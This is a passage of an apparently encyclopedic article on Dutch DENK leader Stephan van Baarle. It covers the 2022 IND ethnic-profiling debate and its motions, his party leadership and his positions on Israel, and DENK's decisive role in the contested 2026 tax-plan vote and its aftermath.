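Van der Burg said the IND should never have considered the field in 2011 and should have stopped in 2017. But he maintained that the data had played no part in the system and that there had therefore been no ethnic profiling.

Van Baarle accepted that the board field was not in the algorithm. He argued that a person assessed the outcome and that, according to the internal documents, staff could see the field in their computer system. An official could therefore have seen "non-Western" and checked a company more strictly, whatever its score. He asked whether Van der Burg could rule this out completely. Van der Burg said he could not, because he did not know what went on in an employee's head.

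This was a significant concession, because in June he had written without reservation that the IND had taken no enforcement action based even partly on the board data. He now had no evidence that anyone had used the data, but could not rule it out. Van Baarle had no evidence of it either. The IND granted 99% of applications for skilled migrants, so there cannot have been many wrongful refusals, but this figure does not show who had to send extra documents or wait longer.

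Van der Burg refused an external inquiry, saying no investigator could find out what officials had been thinking. Van Baarle answered that investigators could interview the staff and examine the decisions. His answer was stronger, because an inquiry could have examined how the IND treated companies without establishing what officials thought. Researchers could have compared companies with the same risk score and checked whether the IND had asked those with non-Western boards for more documents. A difference would not have proved discrimination, since the companies might have differed in other ways, and the files might have been too incomplete to tell. But the comparison would have been a reasonable start, and the IND still had the data.

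They also disagreed about the lawyers' advice. Van Baarle quoted internal documents in which officials wrote that processing the data was, strictly speaking, already ethnic profiling. Van der Burg said the warning applied only if the IND used the field as an indicator. Van Baarle then argued that profiling had taken place regardless, because of the thinking behind the field. This stretched the term, which normally requires selecting people for checks. Recording the data was discriminatory in purpose, but it remained unknown whether this ever affected a company.

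### Two defeats and a shelved model

Van Baarle tabled two motions. In the first (no. 2984), he proposed that the House disapprove of the IND's ethnic profiling. In the second (no. 2985), he called for an external, independent inquiry into the possible consequences, the origins of the policy and whether the IND had shared the data. Van der Burg had already denied in June that the IND had shared the board data with other public bodies.

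At the end of the debate Brekelmans pointed out two errors in the second motion, and Van der Burg confirmed them. The IND had recorded broad categories, not countries of birth, and had kept them in each company's file, not on a blacklist. Van Baarle later revised the motion without correcting either error. He narrowed the request to whether the data had influenced decisions, and asked the government to share the results with the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy.

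The House rejected both motions on 27 September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de IND zich schuldig zou maken aan etnisch* (2022). Only seven groups and independent members supported the motion of disapproval. Labour, GroenLinks and D66 voted against it, even though Dekker-Abdulaziz had said in the debate that the government had literally engaged in ethnic profiling. Perhaps they found a formal disapproval too severe, or the claim of profiling too uncertain.

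All three parties did vote for the inquiry, as did Volt and the independent MP Pieter Omtzigt. The groups in favour held 66 of the 150 seats. The CDA's votes would have carried the motion, but the party sided with the VVD.

Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled no motion but got more out of the debate. Van der Burg promised her that he would inform the House before the IND introduced a new risk model, and that he would disclose all its indicators. The research organisation TNO was already examining a new model for bias. In June, Van der Burg had still expected the IND to start using the model once TNO had finished.

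Van der Burg reported TNO's findings in June 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2023). TNO had found no statistical evidence that the new model's predictions depended on the migrants' nationality. It did see a possible risk for companies that mostly employed migrants of one nationality, but it had too little data to settle the matter.

Another problem was that the IND, when building the model, had assumed that a company was following the rules if the IND had never taken action against it. But a company may have a clean record because nobody checked it. A model trained on such records can end up predicting where inspectors looked in the past rather than where the violations are. TNO recommended that the IND collect new data from a sample of companies. The sample could also help answer a question Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked in the debate,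 which was whether risk models worked any better than random checks.

The IND decided not to use the model until it had done this work, and in June 2023 it was not using any risk model for sponsors. Van Baarle had contributed to this by requesting the debate, but TNO had begun its examination before the debate. TNO's assignment did not cover the old model's effects on companies, which Van Baarle had wanted to investigate.

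### Later motions

On 19 January 2023, Van Baarle returned to the IND case in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2023), grouping it with the childcare benefits scandal, checks on the population register and spying on mosques as examples of biased government policy. He argued that it was unclear what the government had done for the people affected or about the officials responsible, and asked for a protocol for such cases. The following month, Van Huffelen promised him a protocol for discrimination by algorithms. This covered only part of his request, because neither the spying nor the IND's board field depended on an algorithm.

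By March 2025 the PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB governed together, and Van Baarle had to find votes in a more right-wing House. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2025) lists three of his motions put to the vote on 25 March. No. 441 passed because NSC and BBB broke with their coalition partners and joined the CDA, the ChristenUnie and the left. Only D66 and the Party for the Animals joined DENK in supporting no. 442, which failed. GroenLinks-Labour and Volt also backed no. 443, but it still fell far short of a majority.

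## Leading DENK since August 2023

Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet fell in July 2023, which led to an early election that November. Farid Azarkan, who had survived the party board's attempt to expel him in 2020, announced that he would leave politics. Van Baarle succeeded him as group leader on 3 August, at age 31. He announced in a video with Azarkan that he also wanted to be the party's lead candidate, and the board confirmed his candidacy on 10 September.

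Van Baarle said it was important for a new generation to take responsibility, and promised to fight racism, exclusion and xenophobia even harder. He told the television programme EenVandaag that DENK should become a broad people's party. His opposition to a new sex education curriculum, which he thought came too early for primary school children, could appeal to conservative voters outside DENK's usual base.

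The party has not become much broader so far, at least in seats, winning three in both 2023 and 2025. Van Baarle received 161,730 personal votes in 2023 and 156,427 in 2025, a fall of about 3%. Both figures are far higher than his result in 2021, when he was not yet the lead candidate, but many Dutch voters choose the first name on their party's list. In March 2026 he also supported DENK's list for the municipal council in The Hague by standing in 38th place, and received 1,026 votes.

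### A group of three

A group leader speaks for the party in the main debates and negotiates with the other leaders. DENK's leader also has to do much of the ordinary committee work, because the party's three MPs follow the same ministries as parties with more than twenty seats. Before becoming leader, Van Baarle sat on committees including education, agriculture, infrastructure and social affairs. He later sat on eight committees, among them foreign affairs, defence, European affairs, and asylum and migration. Doğukan Ergin took over algorithms and also dealt with taxes.

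The House normally votes by group, so DENK's three MPs usually count as a block. Their votes rarely affect the outcome when a coalition has a majority. Until 2026, Van Baarle was better known nationally for what he said about Israel and Gaza than for how his group voted.

### Israel and Gaza

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Van Baarle criticised Dutch shows of support for Israel, which he called an apartheid state. DENK stayed away from the House's commemoration of the victims. Van Baarle said the cabinet should point out that cutting off water, electricity and food to Gaza was a war crime.

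DENK shared maps online in which the Palestinian flag covered both Israel and the occupied territories. Van Baarle explained that he supported a single state under Palestinian rule, with equality between Muslims and Jews.

In a House debate on 24 October he used the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free". Other MPs called it antisemitic because it left no room for the State of Israel. When Sylvana Simons repeated it, the Speaker, Vera Bergkamp, stopped her. A narrow majority then backed a motion that called the slogan incitement to violence, although an earlier legal ruling had found it was not illegal.

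His explanation of the maps answers only part of the criticism. His critics correctly understood that a single state between the river and the sea would mean the end of Israel as a separate state, but they disagreed with him about what this would mean for the Jews living there. Van Baarle promised them equality, but it is hard to see how he could guarantee both equality and Palestinian rule, since voters with equal rights might choose a different government.

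In March 2024, Van Baarle and Thierry Baudet, leader of the far-right Forum for Democracy, were the only group leaders who did not support a statement against antisemitism. Van Baarle's position on Israel came up again two and a half years later, in an argument that began over income tax.

### Why the tax plan needed DENK

D66, the VVD and the CDA have governed together since February 2026 under Rob Jetten of D66. They hold 66 of the 150 seats and need at least ten opposition votes to pass a law. *Hollanda’da DENK Tartışması Yeniden Gündemde* (Ergün, 2026) reports that the coalition could not agree on where to find those votes for the 2027 tax plan. The VVD wanted a deal with right-wing parties, which had demands on abortion, migration and nitrogen policy. D66 and the CDA instead reached a deal with Jesse Klaver's left-wing party PRO and the pro-European party Volt.

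PRO and Volt had proposed an amendment that shifted about 1 billion euros of tax from work to wealth. Gore-Langton (2026) explained in *Coalition in crisis as tax plan passes without VVD support* that most of the money would reduce a planned rise in the lowest rate of income tax. To pay for it, returns on savings and investments would be taxed at 35.5% up to 60,000 euros a year and at 38.5% above that, instead of the original plan's single rate of 36%. Leaving allowances aside, an investor with a return of 50,000 euros would pay 250 euros less than under the original plan, and one with a return of 100,000 euros would pay 700 euros more. The amendment also restricted an arrangement in which parents promise their children money on paper to reduce gift and inheritance tax.

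The VVD considered this a breach of the coalition agreement. Its group leader was now Ruben Brekelmans, who had argued with Van Baarle about the IND's records in 2022. Brekelmans warned that the VVD would vote against the whole plan if the amendment passed.

A few hours before the vote on the tax plan on 12 November, Van Baarle had still not committed to supporting or opposing it. He told the news agency ANP that he could imagine supporting a shift in taxes from work to wealth, but that DENK would judge the package as a whole (Nieuws.nl, *DENK over belastingplan*, 2026). He called the plan as it stood "not sufficient" and said DENK's vote would depend partly on what happened to its motions to lower the taxes on fuel and groceries, which the cabinet had advised the House to reject.

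The amendment passed that evening with 79 votes, as Hart van Nederland's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingvoorstel PRO en Volt* (2026) reported. DENK voted for it, but it would have passed by 76 to 74 even if DENK had voted against. The Socialist Party supported the amendment but not the plan as a whole, which passed by only 76 to 74. If DENK had switched sides, the plan would have failed by 73 to 77.

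So Van Baarle was right to say afterwards that DENK's votes had been decisive, but every other party in the majority could have said the same. The Party for the Animals, for instance, had announced a day earlier that it would vote against. According to Gore-Langton, it changed its mind after D66 and the CDA agreed to raise the tax on private jets and drop an increase in train fares.

### The VVD's own approach to DENK

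Like D66 and the CDA, the VVD wanted DENK's votes. *Terwijl Yesilgöz moord en brand schreeuwde onderhandelde VVD stiekem met DENK*, published on the left-wing opinion site Joop, summarised an investigation by the newspaper NRC. When the House was about to vote, Van Baarle asked for another half hour to think. The VVD used that time to let DENK know that Eelco Heinen, the party's finance minister, was happy to help find a solution. VVD politicians had also held out the prospect of at least 100 million euros for a temporary cut in the road tax on company vans, which DENK could have presented as its own success.

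The two parties disagree about what the VVD wanted in return. DENK said the VVD wanted to defeat the entire tax plan, which would have meant a finance minister was working against his own cabinet's bill. The VVD said it was only trying to stop the amendment, partly by defeating a related ChristenUnie motion that the deal depended on. Brekelmans argued that the VVD had no reason to go further, because the plan would have passed without the amendment anyway.

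Heinen had deleted his messages to Ergin, but DENK let the broadcaster RTL Nieuws read them. Dagblad010's *Dit stond in de appjes tussen DENK en VVD-minister van Financiën* (2026) reports that he asked in one message whether he could do anything else to convince DENK. This confirms that he was lobbying the party but does not show which vote he meant. Heinen said his messages were about amendments and motions.

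Hart van Nederland's *VVD'ers niet eerlijk over contact met DENK* (2026) reported that Vincent Karremans, the VVD's infrastructure minister, first said DENK had called him, when in fact he had called DENK five times without an answer and Ergin had called back once. Karremans then said he had called about an amendment on the air travel tax. But he made his last two attempts after the House had voted on the amendments, when only the plan itself remained to be voted on. A VVD spokesperson said Karremans wanted to know what D66 and the CDA had offered. That is possible, and the unanswered calls cannot show what he meant to discuss. But their timing makes it harder to believe that the VVD's interest in DENK ended with the amendment.

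The VVD MP Arend Kisteman also gave the wrong time for his first contact with DENK that day. He said it was around 4 p.m., but Hart van Nederland established that it was shortly after 11 a.m. He later described the earlier contact as a simple request for information.

The vote nearly ended the coalition. On NPO Radio 1's *Belastingplan ingestemd, hoe nu verder?*, the political reporter Lars Geerts called the split unprecedented because the coalition parties disagreed over how to divide public money, the most important thing a cabinet does. The House rejected a motion of no confidence by 116 votes to 34, and after three days of talks the three parties decided to continue. On 17 November the VVD's senators said they would vote for the plan their House colleagues had opposed. According to Hart van Nederland's *VVD-fractie Eerste Kamer gaat voor belastingplan stemmen* (2026), the plan was almost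 certain to pass the Senate.

### What DENK received

The day after the vote, Van Baarle appeared on the talk show Café Kockelmann. He said steps would follow "in the international domain to help people", and that talks about them were under way. He would not say what CDA leader Henri Bontenbal had promised him, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Van Baarle pocht dat DENK de doorslag gaf* (2026). His focus on international steps was surprising, since he had talked about fuel and groceries in his interview before the vote.

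Mona Keijzer, an independent MP, read out Van Baarle's words in the House on 17 November and asked what he had agreed with D66 and the CDA. He said he would not answer as long as she spread "disgusting" accusations about DENK from an Islamophobic and xenophobic point of view, and finished with "Get lost!" When she tried again, he told her this was his answer. The Speaker, Thom van Campen, called it not very courteous but took no further action.

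Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Van Baarle snauwt 'Wegwezen!' en verzwijgt de DENK-deal* (2026) quotes the exchange from the official record. The site is right-wing and openly hostile to DENK, but its main complaint is reasonable. It argued that a party whose votes keep a cabinet's plans from failing should explain what it gets in return, and demanded that Jetten and Bontenbal put any promises in writing. It also pointed out that DENK had publicised Heinen's messages while keeping its own agreement private. DENK showed the messages to remove any doubt about its account of the VVD's lobbying.

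The cabinet also kept its contact with DENK secret. When Geert Wilders, the leader of the PVV, asked for an overview of the messages between the finance minister and DENK, Jetten and Heinen refused. According to Dagblad010's *Heinen weigert appjes naar DENK te delen met Kamer* (2026), Jetten argued that MPs and the cabinet need some room for confidential contact. This is a fair defence of keeping negotiations private, but a weaker one for keeping the result private, because other MPs can hardly check whether the cabinet keeps a promise, or what it costs, if they do not know what was promised. The House knew what the Party for the Animals had received, so it could judge that deal on its merits.

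Van Baarle may also have had little to reveal. He had spoken of continuing talks, and he may have had a promise of further discussion rather than a finished agreement. He could have said so in the House without giving away anything confidential.

### The attacks on DENK's MPs

Other critics attacked the MPs themselves. Gidi Markuszower, who leads his own group in the House, linked them to the Muslim Brotherhood and said that "something ominous" awaited the Netherlands. Annabel Nanninga of JA21 said that "the Islamists" of DENK had settled in the heart of the country's government. Keijzer brought up DENK's position on Israel and told Bontenbal that after the "Saturday people" it would be the turn of the "Sunday people", meaning Jews and then Christians. De Kanttekening's *Islamofobe complottheorieën over deal met Denk* (2026) collected these remarks.

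DENK's position on Israel, which Van Baarle had defended in public, is a legitimate subject for criticism. But Keijzer went on to allege a threat against Christians, and a foreign policy position is not evidence of one. The label "Islamist" is also a poor fit for Van Baarle, who is agnostic, and for a deal about income tax and investments.

Sanne van Oosten, a political scientist at Oxford, told the news site NU.nl that the criticism was Islamophobic rather than factual, and that people often see Muslims in politics as a Trojan horse. Martijn de Koning, an anthropologist at Radboud University, similarly described it as Islamophobia when politicians and commentators falsely present the political participation of Muslims, or of people they take for Muslims, as subversion from within. His description also applies to Van Baarle, because it does not depend on the target's actual beliefs.

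Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *NU.nl schuift wantrouwen tegen DENK op islamofobie* (2026) objected that NU.nl had attributed the distrust to the party's Muslim background and never asked what DENK had received for its vote. That was an omission, but it does not weaken Van Oosten's judgement of what Markuszower and Nanninga said, because neither of them was asking about the deal. Keijzer confused matters by combining a similar attack with a question about the deal. Van Baarle then cited her attack as a reason not to answer the question, although the rest of the House also had an interest in the answer.

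Some of the distrust came from within the coalition. In *Quote du jour*, a post on the blog Sargasso, Janos (2026) quoted the VVD MP Ingrid Michon-Derkzen warning that the Netherlands had to be extremely alert to keep political Islam out. Klassiek Liberaal, a conservative wing of the VVD, called the deal shady business with "Erdogan's henchmen" and a reason to leave the cabinet. Ergin advised the group to ask the VVD's own MPs who had been so eager for a deal with DENK.
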